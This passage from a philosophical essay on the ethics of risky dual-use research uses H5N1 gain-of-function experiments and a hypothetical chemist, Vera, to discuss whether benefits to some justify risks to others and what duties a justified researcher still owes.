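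H5N1 has since spread much more widely. *Advancing A(H5N1) influenza risk assessment in ferrets* reports more than 70 confirmed human infections in North America in 2024 and 2025, mainly among people exposed to infected poultry or cattle. Most were mild, but at least one person died. The experimenters warned that a virus like their engineered ones could arise naturally, but according to *Deliberating the scientific evidence base for influenza transmission to raw milk consumers*, none has in the nearly three decades since the first human cases.

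That is only somewhat reassuring, because if the chance of such a variant were 2 per cent a year, there would still be a better than even chance of seeing none in thirty years. The same paper mentions another bird flu, H7N9, some strains of which spread between ferrets but seem unable to cause large outbreaks in people. This casts doubt on how well any ferret experiment predicts what a virus would do in humans, and the doubt applies to the dangers as well as the benefits.

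There is some evidence that scientists use what the experiments taught them. *Immunological and virological questions for H5N1 pandemic emergence*, a recent review, discusses how to assess the new strains and refers to features already known to help bird flu viruses spread between ferrets. It also says that other factors matter. So the knowledge has given some help to people deciding which viruses to worry about, though that is still several steps from saving lives.

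Scientists can assess the risk from a virus without making it more dangerous, by testing samples from nature. *Risk assessment of a highly pathogenic H5N1 influenza virus from mink* found that a virus of the type now circulating could pass between ferrets by direct contact and, to a limited extent, through the air, and described it as a significant pandemic threat. Pulit-Penaloza, Belser and colleagues (2026) tested a related virus taken from a patient in *Risk assessment of avian influenza A(H5N5) virus from the first human case*. It killed the ferrets they infected and sometimes spread by contact, but not through the air.

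These tests have their own risks, because people have to handle dangerous viruses. They also show only what a virus can do now, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know what it might become. That knowledge is the part of the benefit that can be credited to the 2011 experiments, since safer work could have supplied much of the rest. Knowing that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals has some value. But governments already had reason to prepare for a flu pandemic, so the case for the experiments depends on how much more governments did, or will do, because they knew H5N1 might cause one.

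## Why gains to some may not make up for harm to others

Suppose Vera honestly estimates that publishing her method will do more good than harm. She publishes it, the vaccines save 2,500 people, and a poisoner who read her paper kills 40. When the mother of one victim asks why she took the risk, Vera answers that the expected benefits were larger than the expected harms. The mother may accept every figure and still point out that her daughter received none of those benefits.

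This is what people mean when they say that gains to some do not make up for losses to others. Vera has already counted the risks and removed the needless ones, so a more accurate calculation won't help her. The mother doubts that the sum of everyone's gains and losses can justify a loss to her daughter.

### The argument from separate persons

People often accept a loss for a larger gain. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the examples of going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later and saving money for old age. A society that lets some members bear a loss so that others gain more may not be making the same kind of trade, because the gain goes to different people.

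John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* came out in 1971, thought that utilitarians rely on this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes the reasoning he attributed to them, which goes roughly like this:

1. It is rational for a person to accept a cost if this spares her a greater cost.
2. By the same reasoning, it is rational for a member of society to accept a cost if this spares any member of society a greater cost.
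3. So each of us has reason to maximise the total good, even at our own expense or somebody else's.

Rawls denied that gains and harms to different people can be weighed the way one person weighs them within a single life. The person who suffers in the dentist's chair is later spared a toothache, but when one person is harmed for another's benefit, nobody has both the pain and the relief. Nozick made the same objection, writing that "there are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." He thought that talk of an overall social good hides the fact that when someone sacrifices one person for others, that person loses and the others gain.

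Rawls and Nozick drew different conclusions from this. Rawls thought the right principles for a society are ones that everybody would agree to under suitable conditions. Nozick thought each person has rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a better total. He distinguished this from the goal of minimizing violations, since someone with that goal might sacrifice one person to stop five others from being sacrificed. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement to different ideas of what is morally important about being a person.

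Rawls would ask whether everyone, including people who might be poisoned, would accept a rule that let researchers publish methods like Vera's. Nozick would ask whether she sacrificed the victims. It is not clear that she did, because she only exposed them to a risk and had no use for their deaths.

### Whether adding up ignores persons

Utilitarians don't have to think of society as a giant person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can start from the idea that it is rational to keep burdens as small as possible, whoever bears them. The visit to the dentist is the special case in which one person bears them all. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) argues that nobody needs the "silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains and losses across people. It is enough to believe, as most of us do, that it is worse for ten people to be harmed than for one to be harmed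 in the same way.

Chappell (2025) responds to the objection in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* by arguing that the separateness of persons supports aggregation. If separate people matter independently, then five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, and a view that denies this fails to give the other four their due.

These are good replies to the charge that utilitarians are confused, but they don't help Vera with the mother, who can agree that forty deaths are worse than one and that saving 2,500 people is very good. The mother's objection is about compensation, which is the standard way to understand it according to *Separateness of Persons*, an article on utilitarianism.net. Someone who is harmed is compensated if they later receive a greater benefit as a result, but not if the benefit goes to somebody else.

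That is true, but it's less clear how much follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two possible claims in Nozick's statement that there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others. One is that a gain to other people doesn't by itself justify making someone bear a loss. The other is that whoever imposes such a loss wrongs the person who bears it. The second claim needs further argument. An ambulance driver who runs over a pedestrian may have done nothing wrong, even though the pedestrian gets nothing back from the patients the ambulance has saved. Because the daughter got nothing back, Vera can't defend herself just by saying that "the total was positive", but she may have another defense.

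### The falling gold bars

Even a benefit to the person harmed may not justify the harm. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues this with a story, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*. A man called Wealthy wants to give away some of his money but can only do so by dropping gold bars from a hot-air balloon. One bar breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who gets to keep the gold. If the bar had missed him, he wouldn't have got any.

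Shiffrin thinks Unlucky has a claim against Wealthy even though he may well be better off overall, since broken arms heal and gold is valuable. A drowning woman also ends up better off if a rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her out of the water, but she has no such claim against the rescuer. Shiffrin thinks the difference is that the rescuer causes a harm to prevent a greater one, while Wealthy causes a harm to provide a "pure benefit", one that doesn't come from preventing a harm. Similarly, it is permissible to burn someone's arm without their consent if that is the only way to keep their face from burning, but it is much less clear that one may do so to make their face extremely attractive.

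Shiffrin's explanation is that harms are conditions such as pain, injury and death, which leave people's circumstances badly at odds with their will. Harm and benefit are therefore not two directions on one scale. If being harmed just meant ending up lower on a scale than one would otherwise have been, someone who ends up at 421 instead of 422 would have suffered a harm, while someone who goes from −5 to 0 would have received a benefit, although the first person is doing far better.

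A good objection to the story in the lecture notes is that Wealthy could have killed someone. Dropping gold bars on people would be wrong even if every bar missed, so the story may seem bad because of the danger and not because gold is a pure benefit. Another possibility raised in the notes is that the drowning woman would have agreed to a broken arm, while Unlucky might not have agreed to his. Shiffrin replies that the difference remains even if both are equally likely to consent. The burned-arm example avoids the first objection, since nobody's life is in danger, but not the second, because people vary much more in what they would suffer for beauty than in what they would suffer to avoid a burned face. Still, preventing a harm is plausibly a better reason for hurting people than making their lives even nicer.

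Vera's vaccines prevent disease, so they are not pure benefits, and Shiffrin's asymmetry is not a reason against publishing. The mother's complaint is instead that the vaccines helped other people. If a discovery will make everybody richer, including the people it harms, the benefit reaches the right people but may be the wrong kind to make up for the harm.

### What counts as a benefit on Forge's rule

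In Rappert and Selgelid, Forge applies a stricter version of this idea to research. He follows the philosopher Bernard Gert, who distinguishes moral rules from moral ideals. The rules forbid harming others, and anyone who breaks them must be able to justify it. The ideals encourage people to prevent harm but don't require it. Forge thinks scientists likewise must avoid research that can have harmful outcomes unless they can justify it, and are encouraged to do research that prevents harm.

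This is why Forge lets a good use of research offset a bad one only if the good use prevents harm. He calls other uses "neutral", however much people enjoy them, and does not count them towards the justification. In his example of a physicist who reprocesses nuclear fuel, disposing of hazardous waste counts in favour of the project, but supplying cheap new fuel apparently does not.

The American government's study of gain-of-function research can show what the rule excludes. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the national advisory board wanted the study to cover five kinds of benefit, which Forge's rule would seem to treat as follows:

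| Benefit | Whether it can offset a risk of harm |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, treatments and tests | Yes |
| Better monitoring of outbreaks | Yes, if it leads to less illness |
| Better-informed policy | Yes, if it leads to less illness |
| Scientific knowledge | Only as a means to preventing harm |
| Economic gains | Not if they are only profits |

The rule therefore gives no weight to knowledge for its own sake, which scientists who defend pure research tend to emphasise. Prizes, careers and national prestige don't count either, but few people would openly offer these as reasons to endanger strangers.

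The rule is hard to apply to whole projects. Ammonium nitrate, one of Forge's examples of a dual-use material, is a fertiliser that people have also used in bombs. It prevents harm if it grows wheat for people who would otherwise go hungry, and is neutral if it grows roses. Electricity from new fuel rods runs both hospital ventilators and games consoles. A researcher would have to estimate how much of each use prevents harm and count only that part. This is possible, but the rule is then less strict than it looks, since most useful things prevent some harm to somebody.

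Forge's argument for the rule also has a gap. He points out that we can impartially refrain from harming anyone, but we can't impartially benefit everyone, because our help is limited and we have to favour some people. But we can't prevent harm to everyone either. The argument supports a distinction between harming and helping, but Forge also needs a distinction between preventing harm and providing pure benefits. Shiffrin's cases provide some support for that, but they suggest that pure benefits should count for less, rather than for nothing.

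Forge's rule concerns the kind of benefit, not who gets it. A project that protected Europeans from influenza but exposed only Africans to the risk of the virus escaping could satisfy the rule if it prevented enough harm.

### Fair treatment for each exposed person

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk, thinks the main fault of ordinary risk analysis is that it lets gains to some people make up for harm to others. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk*, one of the myths is that we should decide about risks by weighing the total risks against the total benefits. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden. The economic gains to Swedes as a whole may outweigh the damage to their health, but the people who live near the factory bear all of that damage and get only a small share of the money.

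Hansson contrasts this with mainstream economics, which doesn't count a gain to one person as outweighing a loss to another. Hansson observes that a poor woman loses under both rules. A mainstream economist won't recommend taking money from the rich to give to her if the rich object, but a risk analyst may recommend exposing her to a danger against her will because the same rich people will profit from it.

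Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by other people. The right is not absolute, but apart from exceptional cases, people should override it only when doing so is in the exposed person's own interest. An analyst would have to show that it is acceptable for a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to be exposed to a risk, whereas traditional analysis requires showing only that the risk is acceptable.

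No one can consult Ms Smith's interests about every car that passes her house, so Hansson considers whole systems of risk-taking instead of individual risks. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes him as saying that someone may override her right not to be put at risk if the risk is part of an equitable system that works to her advantage. Ms Smith benefits from living in a place where people can drive, even if she doesn't benefit from a stranger driving past.

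It is unclear what the system is when the risk comes from a laboratory. If it is science as a whole, nearly every project will pass, because Ms Smith has gained a great deal from antibiotics and clean water. Hardly any project will pass if each counts as its own system, because few experiments help everyone they endanger. It would be better to compare sets of rules. Suppose Ms Smith would be safer if governments allowed most research but prohibited experiments that make influenza more contagious. Then we could not answer her complaint about those experiments by pointing to antibiotics, since she could have had antibiotics without the experiments.

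In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid also mentions doubts about whether the system is equitable. He quotes the law professor Alta Charo, who expects the benefits of this research to go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in richer countries, because they usually have better health care.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

Doctors may not enrol people in a risky trial merely because the results will help others. The Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for research on human subjects, requires researchers to let people choose, as far as they are capable, what will happen to them. It also requires a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of research.

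People who live near a laboratory are not its research subjects, so the rules on consent don't cover them. This can seem arbitrary, because a volunteer must be told the risks and sign a form before scientists infect her with a mild virus, while a laboratory can start work on a deadly one without its neighbours' consent. The laboratory's staff, unlike the neighbours, know about the danger and accepted the job. Nozick remarks that people who voluntarily do risky work are in a sense compensated for it by higher wages. A technician's children could catch the virus at home, though they haven't agreed to the risk and aren't paid for it.

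Nobody could get individual consent from everyone a contagious virus might reach. Selgelid suggests that respect for persons might instead require community consent or democratic decisions. David Relman, a scientist he quotes, called it unethical to put so many members of the public at risk and then consult only scientists.

Democratic decisions would be an improvement, but they can't replace consent. A patient can refuse an operation even if everyone else on the ward votes for her to have it. A majority could also vote for research that benefits the majority and endangers the rest, which the argument from separate persons is supposed to rule out. A virus that escapes in the Netherlands may also kill people in Indonesia, who had no vote. Selgelid recommends international consultation for this reason, though it will at best give those people's governments a say.

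Lack of consent can't by itself make it wrong to put someone at risk, since drivers put pedestrians at risk without their consent. But a volunteer's agreement is part of the justification for exposing her to a risk, so a researcher who exposes people without their agreement needs a reason they could accept.

### A shared risk and a divided one

Imagine a country of 10 million people. A research project will lead to a vaccine that lowers everyone's chance of dying from an infection by 2 in 10,000, but it will also raise everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 through accidents and misuse. On average, the vaccine will save 2,000 people and the project will kill 1,000.

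In another version of the case, everyone in the north gets the vaccine, and nobody in the south does. The dangerous work takes place in the south, and the harm stays there. Each half has 5 million people, and the totals are the same as before.

| Version | People affected | Chance of death removed | Chance of death added | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
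| Shared | All 10 million | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Divided | 5 million in the north | 4 in 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Divided | 5 million in the south | 0 | 2 in 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Someone who only adds up expected lives will see no difference between the two versions, since both save 1,000 more people than they kill. Forge's rule doesn't distinguish them either, because the benefit in both is preventing deaths.

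On Hansson's view, the shared and divided versions are very different. In the shared version, every resident's chance of dying falls by 1 in 10,000, so the scientists can tell each resident that the project is in her interest. It would be strange to forbid it for the sake of people who would all choose it for themselves. In the divided version, the scientists can say this only to northerners. A southerner's chance of dying rises by 2 in 10,000, and the only benefit they can point to is that northerners are safer.

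Consequentialists can object to the divided version too, if they care about who gains and who loses as well as the total. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. Suppose southerners are poorer and live shorter lives, so a southerner's death counts *v* times as much as a northerner's. The divided project is then worth 2,000 − 1,000*v*, which is negative if *v* is more than 2. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks southerners have a right not to be exposed, because the extra weight disappears if the two groups are equally well off.

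The shared version is harder to accept than it first appears. About 1,000 people will die because of the project. If the two risks are independent, each of them had only a 2 in 10,000 chance of otherwise being among the 2,000 people the vaccine saves, so probably none of the dead gained anything from the project except a better chance of survival. Their families could make the same complaint as the mother of Vera's victim.

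### Driving and medicine

If an uncompensated loss were enough to make an act wrong, many ordinary activities would be wrong. People driving to work sometimes kill pedestrians. A drug that saves 99 patients out of 100 may kill the other through an allergic reaction, and nothing compensates that patient. Patients can often consent to such risks, but infants and unconscious people can't, and neither can people who live near a hospital that treats infectious diseases.

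Nozick discusses Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to a pool of risks, in which each person may impose normal risks on others in pursuing their own aims and in return lets others do the same. Nozick saw that this isn't perfectly fair. A child who is run over never had the chance to impose comparable risks on anyone, and it doesn't help much that the driver was once a child who faced the same danger. He thought it would be fairer to pay everyone for each risk they face, but that working out and making the payments would be enormously cumbersome.

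These examples refute a ban on all uncompensated risk, but they don't support the divided project. Driving is acceptable largely because nearly everyone gains from a system that allows it, as in the shared version. Driving would be much harder to justify if only northerners could own cars and they drove only in the south. Research also differs from driving in that Ms Smith has no laboratory and can't put virologists at risk in return, so any benefit to her has to come from what the research produces.

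### Prospects and results

Contractualists think that a principle must be acceptable to each person it affects, or at least that no one could reasonably reject it. They disagree over the families' complaint about the shared version. Some judge a risky principle by people's prospects when the decision is made, and others judge it by what eventually happens to them.

If we judge by prospects, nobody has a complaint against the shared version, because everybody's chances improve. In the divided version, a southerner can complain about an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 if the project goes ahead, but a northerner can complain about losing a risk reduction of 4 in 10,000 if it doesn't. If only the size of the complaint matters, the northerner's is stronger and the project may proceed. To stop it, a contractualist would have to add that exposing someone to a danger needs more than twice as much justification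 as leaving someone exposed to one. Hansson's requirement is stricter, because on his view a larger benefit to northerners doesn't normally override a southerner's right.

The two versions have the same results. In each, about 1,000 people die who would otherwise have lived, and about 2,000 live who would otherwise have died. Someone dies whichever way the decision goes, so comparing one person's complaint with another's gives a tie. Some people would break the tie by choosing to save the greater number, while those who think killing is worse than letting die might not.

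Judging by results becomes very strict when the benefits are smaller. Suppose the research would only make cosmetics cheaper for 10 million people and would still kill 1,000. No one's saving compares with a death, so the project is wrong however many people save money. That seems right, and it agrees with Forge's rule. But delivery vans also kill people every year, and no one's parcel compares with a death, so the same reasoning would rule them out. Hardly anyone thinks we should abolish them.

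There is a better argument for looking beyond prospects. Suppose all the added risk in the shared version comes from a virus that kills everyone with a certain rare gene and is harmless to everyone else. One person in 10,000 has the gene, and nobody has been tested. As far as anyone knows, each resident faces an added risk of 1 in 10,000, which the vaccine more than makes up for. But the project is certain to kill the people with the gene, and the scientists can hardly defend it to them by saying that nobody had been tested.

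In *One by One*, a thesis on the separateness of persons, Steuwer argues for a contractualism that discounts a possible harm only by its objective risk. On this view, someone with the gene would presumably have as strong a complaint as someone facing certain death, while someone whose fate is really a matter of chance would have a weaker one. This seems a reasonable compromise. Vera's case is closer to chance, because nothing about the forty victims marked them out before she published.

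The harms that research risks also tend to come all at once, which weakens the argument from results. An added risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for each of 10 million people could mean that about 1,000 of them will almost certainly die. It could also mean a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 and a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies. In the second case, the scientists aren't sacrificing some lives for certain to save others, although they may be risking something worse.

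People may also react more strongly to harm when they can identify the victims. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, compares two chemicals that each make 5 people in 1,000 ill. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The other raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and nobody can tell which 5 of the 15 patients would otherwise have been healthy. Hansson notes that societies spend much more to save identified people than statistical ones, though the suffering seems to be the same. The forty people whom the poisoner killed are known by name, and their families can confront Vera. Nobody can identify the 2,500 people whom the vaccines saved, including those people themselves, so none of their mothers will write to her.

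### Where totals take over

Forge says that modern moral philosophers who believe in rules don't usually regard them as absolute. Many people who would refuse to kill one person to save five would agree to do it to save a million. On this view, once the stakes pass some threshold, the right choice depends on the total harm and benefit.

The divided project saves two people for each one it kills, which is probably below most people's threshold. If the project would stop a pandemic that was going to kill 3 million northerners, few would cancel it to spare southerners a risk of 2 in 10,000. It is much harder to say where between 2,000 and 3 million lives saved the project becomes acceptable. Any exact figure looks arbitrary, because one more life saved can't plausibly turn a serious wrong into a duty.

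Selgelid thinks that small losses of equity are sometimes worth accepting for large gains in welfare. Hansson's principle permits a risk only if the system is equitable and benefits the exposed person, whereas Selgelid suggests that a risk is more acceptable the more fully the system meets these conditions. On his view, the southerners' exposure counts heavily against the divided project but does not by itself rule it out. This approach is less precise than a threshold, but it fits the way people's judgments seem to change gradually as the numbers grow.

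Another kind of threshold applies to the risk each person faces. Perhaps people have a right against serious risks but not tiny ones. Nozick considered setting the limit by expected harm, so that an act violates someone's rights if the harm multiplied by its probability exceeds a fixed amount. But he noted that in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If the limit is low enough to rule out stealing one cent, and we value a life at $5 million, it also rules out a 1 in 500 million chance of killing someone, so nobody would be allowed to drive to the shops.

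Nozick didn't find a principled way to set a higher limit. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, also reports that no one has proposed a credible way to derive one, and adds that it would be implausible to set a limit without considering the benefits. A limit on each act would also fail to control the total risk. If a thousand laboratories each imposed a risk of one in a million on Ms Smith, each might stay within the limit, but together they would expose her to a risk of about one in a thousand. A useful limit would have to apply to their combined risk.

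### What Vera can say to the mother

Unless it is enormous, a positive balance of gains over losses is not enough to justify putting people at risk. The researcher must also be able to say what the arrangement offers those people, and the answer is weaker if it offers them only a pure benefit such as cheaper goods. But imposing an uncompensated loss is not always wrong. A rule against it would forbid the shared project, which everyone would want, and would forbid stopping a pandemic if a few people suffered a small loss as a result.

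This can affect which project scientists ought to choose. Suppose the northerners agree to share the vaccine, so that 1,250 of the 2,000 people it saves live in the south. The vaccine now lowers a southerner's chance of death by 2.5 in 10,000 and the research raises it by 2 in 10,000, so she gains a little. A northerner's chance falls by 1.5 in 10,000. The vaccine still saves 2,000 people, but the scientists can now tell everyone that the project lowers their risk of death. It would be worth saving somewhat fewer people to achieve this, for example if the cost of getting the vaccine to southern villages reduced the number saved to 1,900.

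Real research usually falls between the two versions. An escaped influenza virus could reach almost every country, but people in rich countries would probably get the vaccine sooner. If the optimistic estimates of their benefits were correct, the H5N1 experiments may have been a reasonable gamble for someone in a rich country. We could not conclude the same from those estimates for someone in a country where the vaccine would arrive after the epidemic had passed.

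Vera can tell the mother, if it is true, that before anybody was poisoned her daughter was more likely to be saved by the vaccines than killed by the method. This may not comfort the mother much, but it is a reason that concerns her daughter and not only other people. If the vaccines were never going to reach the place where the daughter lived, Vera can't give that answer. She would have to argue that the good to others was great enough to justify exposing the daughter to the risk.

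## What a researcher still owes when the work is justified

Suppose Vera has a good answer for the mother. Publishing the method improved the daughter's chances overall, and there was no safer way to get the vaccines. The mother accepts this and asks what Vera is going to do now. Vera could say she is very sorry and go back to work. But if a harm can create duties despite being outweighed, she may still owe something to the people her work endangers or hurts, even though she was right to publish.

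### Moral remainders

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that he doesn't mean debts are unimportant. The borrower still owes his friend the weapon and should return it once the friend recovers.

Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what remains when a stronger duty overrides a weaker one. The idea owes much to *Ethical Consistency*, a 1965 essay by Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who thinks the shop shuts at five and then learns that it shuts at six drops the first belief entirely. But someone who wants both to sleep and to watch a film, and chooses the film, still wants to sleep. Williams thought duties were more like desires in this respect.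 People who do the right thing may reasonably regret what they had to leave undone, and their regret doesn't show that they chose wrongly.

Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab would be horrified too, but the driver will feel something more, and we would think badly of him if he didn't. Ehni makes a similar point about a scientist whose published technique someone uses in an attack. Whether the scientist feels guilty may depend on character, and the guilt would have some basis, but feeling guilty is different from owing somebody something.

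### Feinberg's cabin

The standard example of a debt that a justified act leaves behind comes from Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. His argument runs like this:

1. The hiker was justified in doing all of this.
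2. She owes the owner compensation for the window, the food and the furniture.
3. People owe compensation, as opposed to sympathy or charity, only to somebody whose right they have infringed.
4. So it is sometimes justifiable to infringe a right.

Feinberg borrows a distinction from Judith Thomson, who says that people *infringe* a right whenever they act against it and *violate* it only if they also act wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it.

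Feinberg rejects the reply that the owner's right never applied in a blizzard, so the hiker didn't infringe it. He argues that the owner would then have no grievance, and any money she sent him would be a gift. Another view is that in an emergency the owner's right becomes a right that nobody break into the cabin without paying. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013) objects that a hiker who paid would then have infringed nothing, which ignores the fact that she wronged the owner and has to make amends. Chapman, introducing a collection of essays on compensation, attributes to Loren Lomasky the similar thought that the break-in upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore.

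The disagreement affects what would satisfy Vera's obligation. If the owner had only a right to payment, a cheque from an insurance company would be enough. If the hiker has wronged him, she also owes him an acknowledgement. Likewise, the mother might reasonably want an acknowledgement from Vera as well as money.

Feinberg extends the argument to killing with another of Thomson's cases. A man tries to kill someone with a tank and has tied a child to the front of it. The intended victim can survive only by blowing up the tank. Feinberg thinks that blowing it up is justified and leaves no debt to the attacker's heirs, but that it does leave a strong obligation to set things right somehow with the child's parents.

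### The reply that regret is enough

Some people will say that the hiker should pay because she ate the food and burned the furniture, whereas Vera gained nothing from the daughter's death. On this view, if an act was right and the agent did not profit at anyone's expense, regret is fitting but nothing more is owed, because the reasons against the act were already considered and outweighed.

Fives (2024) raises a related difficulty for Williams, who must also explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Many defeated reasons call for neither regret nor apology. A woman who takes the bus because it is cheaper than a taxi, for example, doesn't owe the taxi driver an apology.

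Vera can be left with a remainder without being guilty of anything, just as the hiker owes money but is guilty of nothing. So the reply isn't needed to protect her from being held guilty whatever she did. That would be harsh, since 2,500 people would have died for lack of vaccines if she had kept the method secret. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, argues against believing in situations where everything a person could do is wrong and a proper ground for blame or guilt, but a remainder doesn't require such a situation.

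The hiker's profit also can't fully explain her debt. She should pay for the window she broke, even though she didn't gain a window herself. If she had broken in only to save an unconscious stranger, it would still be unfair to leave the owner with the bill, though the stranger should help pay it. This seems the right model for research. The people the vaccines protected gained most from Vera's method, so it would be fairer for the public to help the poisoner's victims than to leave the whole cost to them or to Vera.

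The comparison gives weaker support for making Vera pay personally. The hiker knew she would damage the cabin and did it herself, whereas Vera created a risk of deaths that a poisoner then chose to cause. The poisoner owes the families far more than she does. A careful bartender whose customer later crashes a car doesn't usually owe the injured people damages either, but it would be cold of him to refuse to tell them what happened that night.

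### Justifications and excuses

Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permissible, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies being fully to blame. The hiker in the blizzard has a justification. She would instead have an excuse if she had wrecked the cabin on a sunny afternoon while delirious from altitude sickness.

Both hikers should pay for the window. The first may break into another cabin in the next blizzard, and she needn't wish that she had acted differently. The second has to admit that the break-in shouldn't have happened, and should do something to prevent another, such as staying off high mountains. A vandal owes everything the second hiker owes and also deserves blame.

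Similarly, if Vera was right to publish, she doesn't owe anybody a promise never to publish such a method again. But a researcher who mails a live virus because a trusted colleague wrongly labelled it dead ought to test the tubes herself from now on, even though she may be blameless.

Researchers sometimes defend their work by saying both that it was worth the risk and that nobody could have known about the risk. These defences conflict, because researchers can't have weighed a risk they didn't know about.

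The survey about John and the cart gives some reason to think that blameless enablers owe less than blameless people who do harm. But John didn't have a good reason for what he did in any version, so the survey doesn't show what people think a justified enabler owes.

### Staying silent after publication

Six months after Vera's paper comes out, a stranger emails her questions that make it plain he is preparing to poison people with her method. If she deletes the email and tells nobody, she might be merely allowing harm, as any other chemist who saw it and kept quiet would be, or she might be completing a harm that she began by publishing the method.

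The closest case in the philosophical literature is the woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Philosophers call her silence "letting oneself do harm". It seems that he comes before other people in danger, but that she may not kill a bystander to reach him. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, compares three ways of classifying her silence:

1. It is part of doing harm, because the killing stretches from the poisoning to the failure to warn. This explains why her own victim comes first. It doesn't explain why she may not run over one person to avoid killing two.
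2. It is a case of allowing harm, but she has special obligations to people she has wronged by putting them at risk. These are strong enough to put her victims ahead of strangers, but not to permit killing a bystander.
3. It belongs in a category of its own between doing and allowing, which Unruh calls "dallowing". This leaves open how much harder it is to justify than allowing harm.

Unruh prefers the second. It seems to exclude Vera, who wronged nobody if she was right to publish. But Unruh also considers a poisoner who wasn't at fault for putting arsenic in the sugar jar, because one of the victims had mislabelled it. Once she finds out, she should still go back to the teapot before helping anyone else. Unruh compares her to Williams's lorry driver, who takes responsibility for a death he couldn't have prevented. If this is right, the special obligation doesn't depend on having done anything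 blameworthy.

Ingmar Persson suspects that special concern for one's own victims is self-indulgent, a wish to keep one's hands clean. This would be a fair criticism of a poisoner who stopped a man from drinking her tea only for the sake of her conscience. But the man has a complaint against her that he has against nobody else, because she put him in danger. That gives her a reason to save him even if she cares nothing for her conscience.

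Vera's position also differs from the poisoner's because the man who wrote the email will do the killing if anyone does. Her silence therefore can't make her a killer, though it can let her paper contribute to a killing. Staying silent is best described as allowing harm, and she has an additional reason not to do so that other chemists don't have. If Uniacke is right that enablers have stronger duties to prevent harm than bystanders, Vera should accept more trouble to stop him than other chemists should, though in practice she only has to ring the police.

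Her silence could be worse than this if the case for publishing depended on her staying alert. Suppose the method was expected to save 2,500 people and an attack would kill 100,000. Vera put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent if she reported suspicious enquiries and 4 per cent if she didn't. On average, publishing saves 500 more people than it kills if she reports them, and kills 1,500 more than it saves if she doesn't. If she never meant to report anyone, she had no justification for publishing. If she did mean to but ignores the email, she abandons the precaution that made publishing acceptable. Answering the stranger's questions would be worse still, because she would be knowingly helping him.

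The duty need not end when Vera retires. Unruh thinks that an institution that persists over time can let itself do harm. A city council that bought faulty train switches lets itself do harm if it refuses to replace them, whereas a campaign group that could have pressed for new ones merely allows harm. A university that still hosts Vera's instructions on its website is in a similar position to the council. If it learns of a planned attack, the author's departure doesn't excuse it from acting.

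### Four duties and their limits

Ehni examines four duties that a scientist might have:

1. not to carry out a certain type of research;
2. to look systematically for harmful applications, so as to warn of them;
3. to inform public authorities about such dangers;
4. to keep dangerous results secret.

He accepts all four, but only as imperfect duties, which leave room for judgement about when and how to act. He applies Kant's test of whether everyone could follow the opposite rule. A world in which nobody ever stopped research is conceivable, so stopping is not a perfect duty. But rational people wouldn't want to live in it, because the research might harm them, so stopping is an imperfect duty. The four could hardly all be perfect duties anyway, since looking for harmful applications may require more of the research that scientists would have to stop under the first duty.

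This looseness suits a scientist planning the next few years, but not Vera when she reads the email. Helping people is also one of Kant's imperfect duties, and nobody thinks it leaves much discretion about whether to rescue a child drowning a few feet away.

While the research is going on, the main duty is to reduce the risk, because benefits do not justify a risk one could avoid without losing them. This duty ends where another precaution would do more harm through lost vaccines than it would prevent in accidents. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, distinguishes lowering a risk one has imposed from making up for a harm with some other benefit, as when a meat eater gives money to an animal charity, which doesn't help the animal that was eaten. Likewise, Vera can't skip an easy safety check and give the money she saves to a hospital. Unruh suggests that the reason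 against risking harm applies to each possible victim separately. If so, making one laboratory safer doesn't entitle a university to neglect another in a different town.

Vera may also have to restrict details that readers could misuse. But vaccine makers may need the same details, and secrecy may not last. Ehni reports that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the philosopher Hans Jonas both doubted that anyone could suppress scientific results for long. That is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but a few months' delay can still help if somebody is working on an antidote. Authors can't assume that editors will restrict dangerous details for them. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none of which reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds.

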